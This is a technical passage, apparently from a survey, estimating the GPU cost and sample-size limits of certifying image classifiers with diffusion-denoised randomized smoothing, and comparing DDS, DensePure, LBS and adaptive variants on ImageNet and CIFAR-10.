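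Numerical precision may matter more. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Neither paper gives the precision alongside its timing, but the A800 run very likely used one of the GPU's faster, less precise modes. It completed ten thousand denoiser passes in 232 seconds, which requires at least 48 trillion operations per second, well above the ordinary 32-bit limit. The same code should take much longer in full 32-bit precision. Rounding errors can change some votes, but like any other change to the base classifier, they don't invalidate the proof.

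A more efficient denoiser would reduce GPU time the most. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* describes an image generator that needs 118.6 billion operations per pass at 256 × 256, about a tenth of the older model's total. However, it can't directly replace the older model because it works on compressed images, and Gaussian noise on the pixels doesn't remain the same kind of noise after compression. DDS depends on matching the noise level to a timestep, and that match would no longer hold.

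### From one certificate to a table of results

A research paper needs enough certificates to estimate certified accuracy, usually at three noise levels. Each noise level requires a full new set of noise samples. Certifying 1,000 images at three levels on an A800 therefore takes

1,000 × 3 × 232 seconds = 696,000 seconds, or about 193 GPU-hours.

ImageNet's validation set, which researchers generally use for testing, has 50,000 images. Certifying all of them at a single noise level takes

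50,000 × 232 seconds = 11.6 million seconds, or about 3,200 GPU-hours.

That is 134 days on one GPU, or about 17 days on eight. The slower timings raise the totals in proportion.

| GPU-hours at N = 10,000 | A800 | A100, with BEiT-large | RTX A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, three noise levels | 97 | 195 | 235 |
| 1,000 images, three noise levels | 193 | 390 | 470 |
| 50,000 images, one noise level | 3,200 | 6,500 | 7,800 |

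These totals cover one version of one method. A researcher who wants to compare four classifiers, or test several settings of a new method, must repeat the computation for each one. According to *LipNeXt*, smoothing methods are usually tested on at most 1,000 images because of this computational burden. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet images, while Zhang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues each certified 500.

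Testing fewer images saves GPU time but makes the results less precise. If the true certified accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 test images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 50,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images and four times the GPU time. A two-point lead over a method tested on a different sample of 500 images is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. Comparing both methods on the same images is more reliable because neither can benefit from an easier sample.

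The cost also limits the choice of noise levels, since testing one more level on 1,000 images takes about 64 GPU-hours on an A800.

### Prediction costs seconds

Someone who only needs the smoothed classifier's label can use the prediction procedure, which needs far fewer noise samples than certification. With 100 samples, DDS takes about 2.3 seconds on the A800 and 5.6 seconds on the A6000. On the A100 it takes about 6 seconds at a batch size of 32, because 100 samples need four batches.

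This is a hundredth of the GPU time that certification takes, but it is still much more than ordinary classification needs. A plain ResNet-50 takes about a millisecond per image in batches, based on Zhang and colleagues' figure of 11 seconds for 10,000 images. A DDS prediction on the same GPU takes about 5,000 times as long.

The standard test leaves little room to use fewer copies. Carlini and colleagues give ten as an example of a small number of noisy copies for prediction, but at the usual 99.9% confidence, even ten identical votes are not enough to return a label, because two equally likely labels would produce a unanimous result about once in 500 tries. Eleven identical votes are just enough, and images with less decisive votes need more copies. Cohen and colleagues cut abstentions by two thirds by going from 100 copies to 1,000, but 1,000 copies would take DDS between 23 and 56 seconds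 per image.

A service that classifies a million photographs a day would need less than 20 minutes of GPU time per day with a plain ResNet-50. DDS prediction with 100 noise samples per photograph would need about 27 A800s running continuously. Certifying every photograph with 10,000 samples would need about 2,700 A800s.

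## How many noise samples does a certificate need?

GPU time is proportional to the number of noise samples N, so the most direct way to reduce it is to draw fewer samples. The proof remains just as strong because the lower bound on pA falls to allow for the smaller sample, but the certified radius shrinks by an amount that depends mainly on how divided the votes are.

### The ceiling on the radius

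Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, a finite number of votes can't prove that pA is 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound, as Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it, is the smallest p for which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability above α. Here α is the permitted chance of error, usually 0.001. The probability that all N votes agree is p^N, so after a unanimous vote the bound is the value at which

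p^N = α, or p = α^(1/N)

A unanimous vote is the best possible result, so no certificate from N samples can have a radius above

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The table gives the highest possible bound for α = 0.001. With 10,000 samples, that bound is 0.99931, so even after a unanimous vote, about one noisy copy in 1,450 could receive another label.

| Noise samples N | Highest bound on pA | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
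|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noise samples. At σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius to 0.80 even with a perfect denoiser and classifier, so DDS certifies nothing at radius 1.0. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.60, so their certified accuracy falls from 38.1% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0.

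Getting past the ceiling by drawing more samples takes a lot of compute. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25 would take about 218,000 samples that all receive the same label, or 84 minutes per image on an A800. At σ = 0.5, the same radius requires only that 97.7% of noisy copies receive the winning label, which 10,000 samples can establish if the true share is a little higher.

The ceiling also applied when Salman and colleagues certified commercial image-recognition services. They usually drew 100 noise samples per image at noise levels of at most 0.25, which limited the radius to 0.38. In one test on Azure's service, drawing 1,000 samples per image raised the limit to 0.62, and certified accuracy also rose.

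Voráček found that the standard bound is slightly too cautious. A count of N votes can take only N + 1 values, so the actual chance of error is usually below the permitted 0.1%. Adding a random number to the calculation brings the chance of error to exactly 0.1% and gives a better bound from the same votes. The gain is largest near unanimity, but even for 10,000 unanimous votes, the median certified radius rises only from 3.20σ to 3.23σ.

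### Images with divided votes

When votes are divided, pA itself limits the radius, and extra samples soon stop helping. If 80% of noisy copies receive the winning label, unlimited samples would give a radius of 0.842σ. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound gives the following results for finite samples with the same 80% share. The times are for DDS on an A800.

| Noise samples N | Lower bound on pA | Radius | Share of the limit | GPU time |
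|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.654 | 0.395σ | 47% | 2.3 s |
| 1,000 | 0.758 | 0.701σ | 83% | 23 s |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.797σ | 95% | 3.9 min |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.828σ | 98% | 39 min |

The gap between the lower bound and the true share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. At σ = 0.5, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples takes another 35 minutes and adds less than 0.02 to this image's radius. For an image with unanimous votes, the same increase in samples adds 0.31.

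Certified accuracy counts the images whose certified radius reaches a threshold, so using fewer samples matters only for images close to that threshold. The best DDS result at radius 0.5 is 71.1%, with σ = 0.25. Reaching that radius requires a true pA of at least 97.7%. To certify this, the correct label needs about 97.9% of the votes with 100,000 samples, 98.2% with 10,000 or 99.1% with 1,000. Cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 would mostly affect images whose correct label gets between 98.2% and 99.1% of the votes. With 100 samples, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would be zero, because the largest radius that 100 samples can certify is 0.38.

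A different formula can also enlarge the radius without more samples. The usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA), assumes that every vote the winner doesn't get goes to a single rival. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, this formula gives no certified radius, but the original formula, which uses both probabilities, gives about 0.36σ before any allowance for sampling error. Voráček compared the two formulas on a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, splitting the permitted 0.1% error between the bounds on the two probabilities. The average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Cohen and colleagues had observed that the remaining votes typically go to one runner-up, which would suggest a smaller gain. Voráček's classifier had no denoiser, so the gain for DDS could be different.

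### Cutting the number for every image

The usual figure of 10,000 noise samples per ImageNet image comes from Salman and colleagues, who cut the number from 100,000 because they lacked the compute and noted that more samples would improve all their results. The cut only slightly reduces the certified radius of most images whose noisy copies get different predictions. With 80% agreement, the radius shrinks by about 4%. The main loss is for images with full agreement, whose radius drops from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

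Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, studied how much further the number could fall. For images with a pA of about 0.8 or more, they derived an approximation for the share of the unlimited-sample radius that remains:

share ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√N

At 99.9% confidence z is 3.09, so N samples certify about 1 − 5.1/√N of the unlimited-sample radius. That gives 49% for 100 samples, 84% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000, within about two percentage points of the exact figures for 80% agreement. The approximation overestimates the share when votes are nearly unanimous. If pA is 0.99999, the unlimited-sample radius is 4.26σ, and the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify is 75% of that.

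Their experiments used the noise-trained classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The average certified radii on ImageNet were as follows.

| Noise level σ | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |

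According to the paper's abstract, cutting the number of samples by one or two orders of magnitude usually reduces the average radius by about 20%. For a hundredfold cut, that figure is reasonable only when starting from 100,000 samples, where the approximation predicts a 15% loss. A hundredfold cut from 10,000 samples removes about half of the average radius on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

DDS already uses only 10,000 samples on ImageNet, so it could make one more tenfold cut for a similar loss in average radius. Certification on an A800 would then take 23 seconds instead of nearly four minutes. But the average radius doesn't show the losses at large radii. With 1,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is 2.46σ, so DDS would lose all of its 38.1% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and all of its 13.1% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0.

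### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed N wastes samples on easy cases. For example, an image is certifiably robust at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5 only if pA is at least 84.1%. If pA is 99%, an ideal procedure could confirm that the image meets this threshold with about 50 samples on average. If pA is 80%, it would need about 1,150 to conclude that pA is below the threshold. Real procedures need more because they don't know pA in advance.

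Voráček uses confidence sequences, which let the procedure stop at any time without invalidating the confidence level. They give a new interval as votes arrive, with a 99.9% chance that all the intervals are correct at once. Recomputing the ordinary bound after every batch and stopping once it is high enough would invalidate the confidence level, because each check adds another chance of error and the total can exceed 0.1%.

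One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error of 0.1% among a series of checks. Each check takes place only after the number of samples has grown by a fixed factor, such as two. Later checks get smaller parts of the error, and all the parts together add up to at most 0.1%.

The other construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of pA, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on each vote in turn, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler's money reaches 1,000 units, the procedure rules that value out. A single set of bets works for every possible value, so the extra computation is small.

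Voráček tested both constructions on CIFAR-10 classifiers. At radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 samples per image on average, compared with 1,976 for the adaptive method in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, which tries a few preset sample sizes in turn. At radius 2.0, the figures were 2,130 and 4,623. The savings varied between models. With a retrained classifier, the betting method needed 2,206 samples at radius 0.5, compared with 4,150 for the older method.

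On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues measured 24.9 seconds per image for the betting method and 123.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was nearly the same, at 45.6% and 45.4%. If time is proportional to the number of samples, the betting method used about 20,000 samples per image. DDS normally draws only 10,000, so the fivefold saving wouldn't carry over to it. A test at a single small radius could still save a great deal, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

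Neither experiment included a diffusion denoiser. The guarantee would still hold with one, because a confidence sequence depends only on the votes. Stopping early has two practical drawbacks. It determines only whether a chosen radius can be certified, not the largest radius that could be. And because a GPU processes noisy copies in batches, stopping partway through a batch wastes the rest. Voráček avoided this by filling each batch with copies of several images.

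### Choosing the number for each image

Someone who wants a radius instead of a yes or no can still vary N between images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, first draw 1% of the maximum number of samples to get a rough range for pA. They then use a precomputed table to find how many samples keep the loss of radius within a chosen limit across that range.

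The best number of samples depends strongly on how many of the votes agree. With σ = 0.5, a maximum of 10,000 samples and a permitted loss of 0.05 in certified radius, an image with 80% agreement needs about 1,000 samples. An image with unanimous votes still needs about 7,100, because its radius is limited only by the number of samples.

Chen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0 with a maximum of 100,000 samples per image. Their method used about 26,000 samples per image on average and cut the time on one RTX 2080 Ti from 962 minutes to 250, with a permitted loss of 0.05 in certified radius. Giving every image 26,000 samples took the same time but reduced the average certified radius from 0.958 to 0.917, and one image's radius fell by 0.35.

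In their experiments at σ = 0.5, 144,400 samples per image could certify a radius of at most 1.95, so certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 0%. When the average number of samples stayed the same but individual images could receive up to 500,000, certified accuracy at that radius was 29.8%. The newly certified images were already robust enough, and only the number of samples had prevented their certification.

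The method uses the pilot votes to choose N and then counts them again in the final bound, but the Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that N doesn't depend on the votes. The confidence level is therefore no longer exactly 99.9%. Voráček calls the approach a heuristic and notes that confidence sequences can adapt N to the votes with a guarantee. Leaving the pilot votes out of the final count would also solve the problem, and would require extra samples equal to at most 1% of the maximum.

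Lin and colleagues measured a much smaller saving for this method on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, where the time per image fell from 123.5 seconds to 109.9. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 45.4% to 41.0%. They don't explain why their results are so much worse than the original ones.

### Predicting the votes

*RRISE* replaces sampling at the time of use with a second network, trained on vote counts from ordinary smoothing, that predicts the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. A calibration step then compares predictions with sampled votes on separate images and sets a margin to subtract from every prediction, so that the result rarely exceeds the true pA. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from sampling, and the compute saved matched the compute used in preparation after about 100,000 images. If DDS broke even at the same number of images, its preparation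 would take about 6,400 GPU-hours on an A800.

The *RRISE* guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because it holds on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. An attacker can therefore choose an unusual image on which the prediction is too high. With sampling, the 99.9% confidence holds for any image, including one an attacker has altered, because the only randomness is in the noise.

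Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, needs no second network. It calculates from the clean image how noise would affect the classifier:

1. Approximate the network near the clean image by a linear function, using the Jacobian, which records how strongly each output responds to each input value. Gaussian noise on the pixels then becomes roughly Gaussian variation in the class scores, and a formula gives its size.
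2. Approximate the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Draw 100,000 sets of probabilities from that distribution and count how often the candidate label has the highest one. Then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

The draws in step 3 take little compute because they don't involve the network. Lin and colleagues report 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time for a CIFAR-10 image fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

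The certificates that Lin and colleagues describe as statistically sound carry a different kind of guarantee from those of randomized smoothing. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the chance error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation in step 2 is close when the class scores vary little, but their proof doesn't bound the error from step 1, and they don't reduce the radius to allow for either error. A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, but the noise at σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 194 on an ImageNet picture.

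Their own results suggest that the errors are large. For ImageNet classifiers without noise training at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified no images at radius 1.0, whereas LBS certified 46.5%. A radius of 1.0 requires a pA of at least 97.7%, and ordinary sampling with 100,000 votes would almost certainly detect such a large majority. If both results are for the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, nearly all the LBS certificates at radius 1.0 are false as statements about the smoothed classifier. Noise training also lowered the certified accuracy of LBS on CIFAR-10, although it greatly improves the certified accuracy of real smoothed classifiers.

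The radius formula's guarantee also doesn't cover the approximate model, because the proof compares two clouds of noisy images that pass through one fixed function, but LBS builds a new linear function for every image.

LBS's speed advantage also depends on comparing it with ordinary smoothing at 100,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, ordinary smoothing would take about 12 seconds per image on the same hardware, nearly as fast as LBS, and would keep its guarantee.

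Lin and colleagues did not test LBS with a diffusion denoiser. In principle, LBS could treat the denoiser and classifier as one network and compute its Jacobian. But it would do so at the clean image, which has none of the noise that the denoiser's timestep specifies. The denoiser's response to tiny changes there is weak evidence of how well it restores a heavily noised image. Computing the exact Jacobian would also take hundreds of backward passes through the 552-million-parameter denoiser.

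## Does denoising each noise sample more than once raise certified accuracy?

Extra denoiser passes can raise certified accuracy, depending on how a method uses them. Running one random chain of denoising steps per noise sample usually does worse than a single pass, but running many chains on the same noise sample and taking a vote over their labels can do much better. The strongest ImageNet results with this voting method took 400 denoiser passes per noise sample, so each certificate would take an estimated 14 to 26 hours on an A800.

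### Why a longer random chain can do worse

In the usual chain, each step estimates the clean image and then mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues compared a full chain with a single pass at σ = 1.0. The single pass gave blurry images that were mostly faithful to the original. The full chain gave sharp, realistic images, but much of the new detail was wrong, and BEiT recognised the images less reliably.

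Their explanation is that the noisy copy contains everything the denoiser can learn about the original. Later steps work only from the output of earlier ones, and each step adds noise, so information about the original can be lost but can't increase. The chain also makes part of the classifier's decision. If the noisy copy could show either a dog or a cat, a single pass produces a blur between the two, while the full chain produces a clear image of one or the other.

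The blur comes from the training objective. A diffusion model is trained to minimise squared error, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by probability. A random chain produces just one of those images, drawn roughly in proportion to its probability. That image looks more like the photographs the classifier was trained on, but it may show the wrong object.

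### A chain that adds no noise

If the fresh noise causes the problem, a sampler that adds none should do better. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with EDM, a deterministic sampler that Karras and colleagues published in 2022. Each step moves the noisy image part of the way towards the current estimate of the clean image, then makes a new estimate at the lower noise level. Because no step adds noise, a given noisy copy always leads to the same clean image. The sampler took 18 steps and 35 denoiser passes, since every step except the last runs the denoiser twice.

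| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One pass | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic chain, 35 passes | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One pass | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | Deterministic chain, 35 passes | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

These figures are shares of denoised images labelled correctly, not certified accuracies.

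The benefit depends heavily on the classifier. At σ = 1.0, the chain added 18 points for the Wide-ResNet but only 3.2 for the transformer, which was already better at recognising blurry images. With the chain, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate at the two higher noise levels. The extra passes seem mainly to compensate for a classifier's difficulty with one-shot denoised images, so the Wide-ResNet's large gain is a poor guide to what the chain would add on ImageNet with a strong classifier such as BEiT.

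At the speeds measured for DDS, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 35 passes per noise sample would take nearly an hour on an RTX A6000, compared with a minute and a half with one pass per sample. Certifying an ImageNet image with 35 passes per sample would take a little over two hours on an A800.

### DensePure puts many random chains to a vote

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random chain but runs it many times on each noise sample. Each run produces one plausible clean image. If 70% of the runs produce a dog image and 30% a cat image, the original was probably a dog, and a vote over enough runs will nearly always choose dog.

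Suppose that, for every noisy copy of a dog picture, a single denoising chain gives the right label 70% of the time. With one chain per copy, pA is 0.70 and the radius is 0.52σ, before any allowance for sampling error. A vote over five chains is right 84% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.98σ. A vote over 40 chains is right more than 99% of the time, and the radius is about 2.5σ. Real noisy copies vary, and for some of them the wrong label is more likely. Voting makes the more likely label win more often, so it lowers accuracy on those copies. If only 40% of the chains give the right label, a vote over five is right 32% of the time and a vote over 40 only about 7%.

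The method works as follows:

1. Find the timestep that matches σ, add noise to the image and rescale it, exactly as in DDS.
2. Run K random denoising chains of b steps each, all starting from this same noise sample.
3. Classify the K resulting images and take the most common label.
4. Count that label as the noise sample's single vote.
5. Repeat for every noise sample, then compute the lower bound on pA and the radius as usual.

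The full chain takes about 260 steps at σ = 0.5, so Xiao and colleagues use only b evenly spaced timesteps. With b = 10, each jump covers about 26 timesteps, and they adjust the noise schedule so that each jump removes the right amount of noise. With b = 1, the method makes the same estimate as DDS. That estimate involves no randomness, so voting over several copies would change nothing.

The main experiments used K = 40 and b = 10, which requires 400 denoiser passes and 40 classifier passes per noise sample. With 10,000 noise samples, one ImageNet certificate takes 4 million denoiser passes.

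The 40 chains count as only one noise sample because they all start from the same noisy copy, and the guarantee depends on how the label varies across independent noisy copies. Voting over the chains changes the base classifier and can raise pA itself, whereas taking 4 million one-pass noise samples would only measure pA more precisely. Those samples would raise the maximum radius from 3.20σ to 4.64σ, which helps images whose noise samples nearly all get the same label, but an image with 80% agreement would gain at most 0.045σ.

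### What the theory covers

Xiao and colleagues support the design with a result about an ideal random chain that starts from a noisy or attacked image xₐ. The probability density of the chain ending at a clean image x is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − xₐ‖² / 2σ²)

where p(x) measures how common such an image is in the data. An image is a likely result if it is both typical of the data and close to xₐ. This is Bayes' rule applied to Gaussian noise.

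They then analyse a simplified method that always returns the single most probable clean image. The boundary between two candidate images with different labels lies halfway between them if they are equally common, and otherwise shifts towards the rarer one by an amount that grows with σ². The region in which the correct image beats every image with a different label is convex (it has no dents or holes). The label is also correct if the method turns an attacked image into a different image of the same class. The full safe region is therefore the union of many convex regions, and may be much larger than the one around the original image.

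The reported radii all come from the formula of Cohen and colleagues, not from this theory, so they hold whether or not the theory describes real images well. Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, and Xiao and colleagues note that finding the largest safe distance within such a union is typically NP-hard, meaning that no efficient solution is known. DensePure also votes over random draws instead of returning the most probable image, which may not have the most probable label. Another theorem by Xiao and colleagues bounds the gap between the ideal chain and a trained one by the diffusion model's training error, but it doesn't cover the error from taking ten large steps.

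### Accuracy with 400 passes per noise sample

Xiao and colleagues used the same diffusion model, BEiT classifier and number of noise samples per image (10,000) as Carlini and colleagues. They tested 500 ImageNet images and ran DDS themselves for comparison. For each radius, the table gives the best result over three noise levels.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
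|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original paper | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DDS, run by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

In the DensePure study, DensePure's certified accuracy was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of DDS at radius 0.5 and 6.8 to 11.2 points higher at the larger radii. Against the figures in the original DDS paper, the lead would be 6.7 to 16.5 points. The smaller gains are the fairer measure because both methods ran in the same study. At radius 1.5, more than half of the lead over the original figures disappears because DDS scored higher when the DensePure study reran it.

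Xiao and colleagues don't explain why their DDS results are so much higher. The 8.9-point gap at radius 1.5 is about three times its standard error, so a different random choice of test images probably didn't cause it.

On CIFAR-10 the discrepancy goes the other way. At radius 0.5, DensePure reports 56.2% for its own run of DDS, while the original DDS paper, which used the whole test set, reports 63.0%. DensePure's 64.6% is therefore 8.4 points above its run of DDS but only 1.6 above the original result. At radius 0.25, DensePure's 76.6% is 2.8 points above its run of DDS but 0.1 below the original 76.7%.

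The improvement at large ImageNet radii is still notable because DDS was weakest there. At radius 2.0, DensePure reaches 42.2%, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier classifier trained for smoothing. At radius 3.0, DensePure reaches 25.8% and the earlier classifier 23.4%, whereas the original DDS result was 10 points below the earlier classifier. A certificate of radius 3.0 allows only 3 wrong votes in 10,000, so the vote over 40 chains was almost never wrong for about a quarter of the images.

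Xiao and colleagues also varied the settings separately:

- **Votes.** With ten steps per chain, certified accuracy rose with the number of votes and levelled off at about 40.
- **Steps.** With voting, longer chains gave higher certified accuracy. Without voting, longer chains gave lower certified accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more steps improve the image but also add randomness, which makes it more likely that a chain ends at an image of another class.
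- **Classifier.** A weaker classifier gained more. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images rose from 73% to 81% with a Wide-ResNet but only from 77% to 80% with BEiT. The deterministic sampler showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

The second result agrees with what Carlini and colleagues saw in their images. A single random chain lowers accuracy, and only a vote across several chains recovers the loss and raises accuracy further.

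### A re-run with fewer votes

Lei and colleagues ran DensePure on an A800 with b = 5 and either one or five votes. Their 90-million-parameter classifier has 81.35% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 88.6% for BEiT.

| Method | Passes per noise sample | Time per certificate | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
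| DDS | 1 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| DensePure, one vote | 5 | 17 min 8 s | 76.6% | 57.0% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| DensePure, five votes | 25 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 14.0% |

With one vote, DensePure took more than four times as long as DDS and had lower certified accuracy at every radius above zero. With five votes, it was 3.6 points ahead at radius 0.5 but 2.8 to 5 points behind at radii of 1.0 and above. Lei and colleagues write that DensePure finally surpasses DDS as the votes increase, but their table supports this only at radii 0 and 0.5.

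Xiao and colleagues had found the largest gains at exactly the radii where this version lost accuracy. The number of votes could explain much of the difference. Even a few wrong votes can prevent certification at a large radius, and if 70% of the chains are right, a vote over five fails 16% of the time, while a vote over 40 fails less than 1% of the time. One-shot denoising doesn't have this randomness. The studies also used different classifiers and numbers of steps, which may explain some of the difference.

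Xiao and colleagues also tried a setting that takes less compute, with K = 10 and b = 2, or 20 passes per noise sample. It beat DDS at all three noise levels with two ordinary convolutional classifiers, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNet-152. The five-vote run by Lei and colleagues used 25 passes. Short chains add less randomness, and ten votes remove more of it than five, so when passes are limited, it may be better to run more chains with fewer steps in each. But the experiments used different classifiers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

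### How long would the full version take?

Xiao and colleagues say DensePure takes a long time but give no time per certificate, though it can be estimated from the A800 measurements. DDS took about 23 milliseconds per noise sample, while the five-vote run of DensePure took 314 milliseconds, or 12.6 milliseconds per denoiser pass. Lei and colleagues don't explain why each pass took less time with DensePure, but larger batches are one possible reason.

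At K = 40 and b = 10, a certificate with 10,000 noise samples needs 4 million passes:

- At 12.6 milliseconds per pass, it takes about 14 hours.
- At 23 milliseconds per pass, it takes about 26 hours.

This is an extrapolation from runs with at most 25 passes per noise sample. Using BEiT-large instead of the smaller classifier would add only a little compute, because the classifier runs once for every ten denoiser passes.

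| Setting | Passes per noise sample | Time per ImageNet certificate, A800 |
|---|---|---|
| DDS | 1 | 3 min 52 s (measured) |
| DensePure, K = 5, b = 5 | 25 | 52 min 20 s (measured) |
| DensePure, K = 10, b = 2 | 20 | 42 to 77 min (estimated) |
| DensePure, K = 40, b = 10 | 400 | 14 to 26 hours (estimated) |

Certifying 500 images at three noise levels with the full version would take 21,000 to 39,000 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 to 4.5 years on one A800. The same evaluation of DDS takes 97 GPU-hours. Few research groups have the compute to repeat the full experiment, which may be why the re-run used so few votes.

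### Looking at the image in stages

DDS and DensePure add noise to the image once, and everything afterwards depends on that one noisy copy. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, let the denoiser use the original image at several points along the chain. The chain starts from pure noise and takes 20 evenly spaced steps. A guided step works as follows:

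1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Move the estimate most of the way towards the real input image, by 80% or 90% depending on σ.
3. Mix the result with the current noisy image and add fresh noise.

Each guided step gives the chain some information about the input, obscured by the noise added in step 3. An attacker who changes the input can influence the chain only through these steps, so the proof has to bound how much information they reveal in total.

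To do this, Shpilevskiy and colleagues borrow a method from differential privacy, which studies how much a randomised output reveals about the data behind it. The Gaussian version measures how much one look at an image through noise of standard deviation σ reveals as 1/σ², and adds up these amounts over successive looks. Two looks at σ = 1.41 count for one half each, so together they reveal as much as one look at σ = 1. This makes sense because averaging two independent measurements divides the standard deviation of their noise by 1.41.

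Each step uses part of a budget fixed in advance. The amount can depend on what happened in earlier steps, as long as the total never exceeds the budget. Since the network chooses a separate noise strength for every pixel, the procedure tracks the total separately for each pixel. Guidance stops when the budget runs out, and the remaining steps can't reveal anything more about the input image because they don't use it. With a total budget of 1/σ², the radius formula is the same as for ordinary smoothing at noise level σ.

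The proof requires a budget of 1/σ², but the printed pseudocode starts from 1/σ. The two are equal at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 the pseudocode would reveal more of the image than the certificate allows. This may be a misprint, but the certificates at those two noise levels hold only if the actual code used the smaller budget.

The experiments used BEiT, 10,000 noise samples and 250 ImageNet images, so each image accounts for 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. One variant in the table makes a single-pass estimate once guidance stops, instead of finishing the random chain. Clean accuracy counts an image if the correct label gets the most votes, while certified accuracy at radius 0 also requires a proven majority for that label.

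| Method | Certified, σ = 1.0 | Certified, σ = 1.5 | Certified, σ = 2.0 | Clean, σ = 1.0 | Clean, σ = 1.5 | Clean, σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% | 69.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% | 68.4% | 58.0% | 46.4% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% | 68.4% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Adaptive, one vote | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% | 68.8% | 58.0% | 47.6% |
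| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% | 68.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% |
| Adaptive, single pass after guidance | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

At σ = 1.0, DDS had the highest certified accuracy, and a single random chain scored 4.4 points lower. At the two higher noise levels, the five-vote methods beat DDS by 4 to 8 points. With 250 images, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. For example, the five-vote adaptive method's lead over five-vote DensePure is only three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0.

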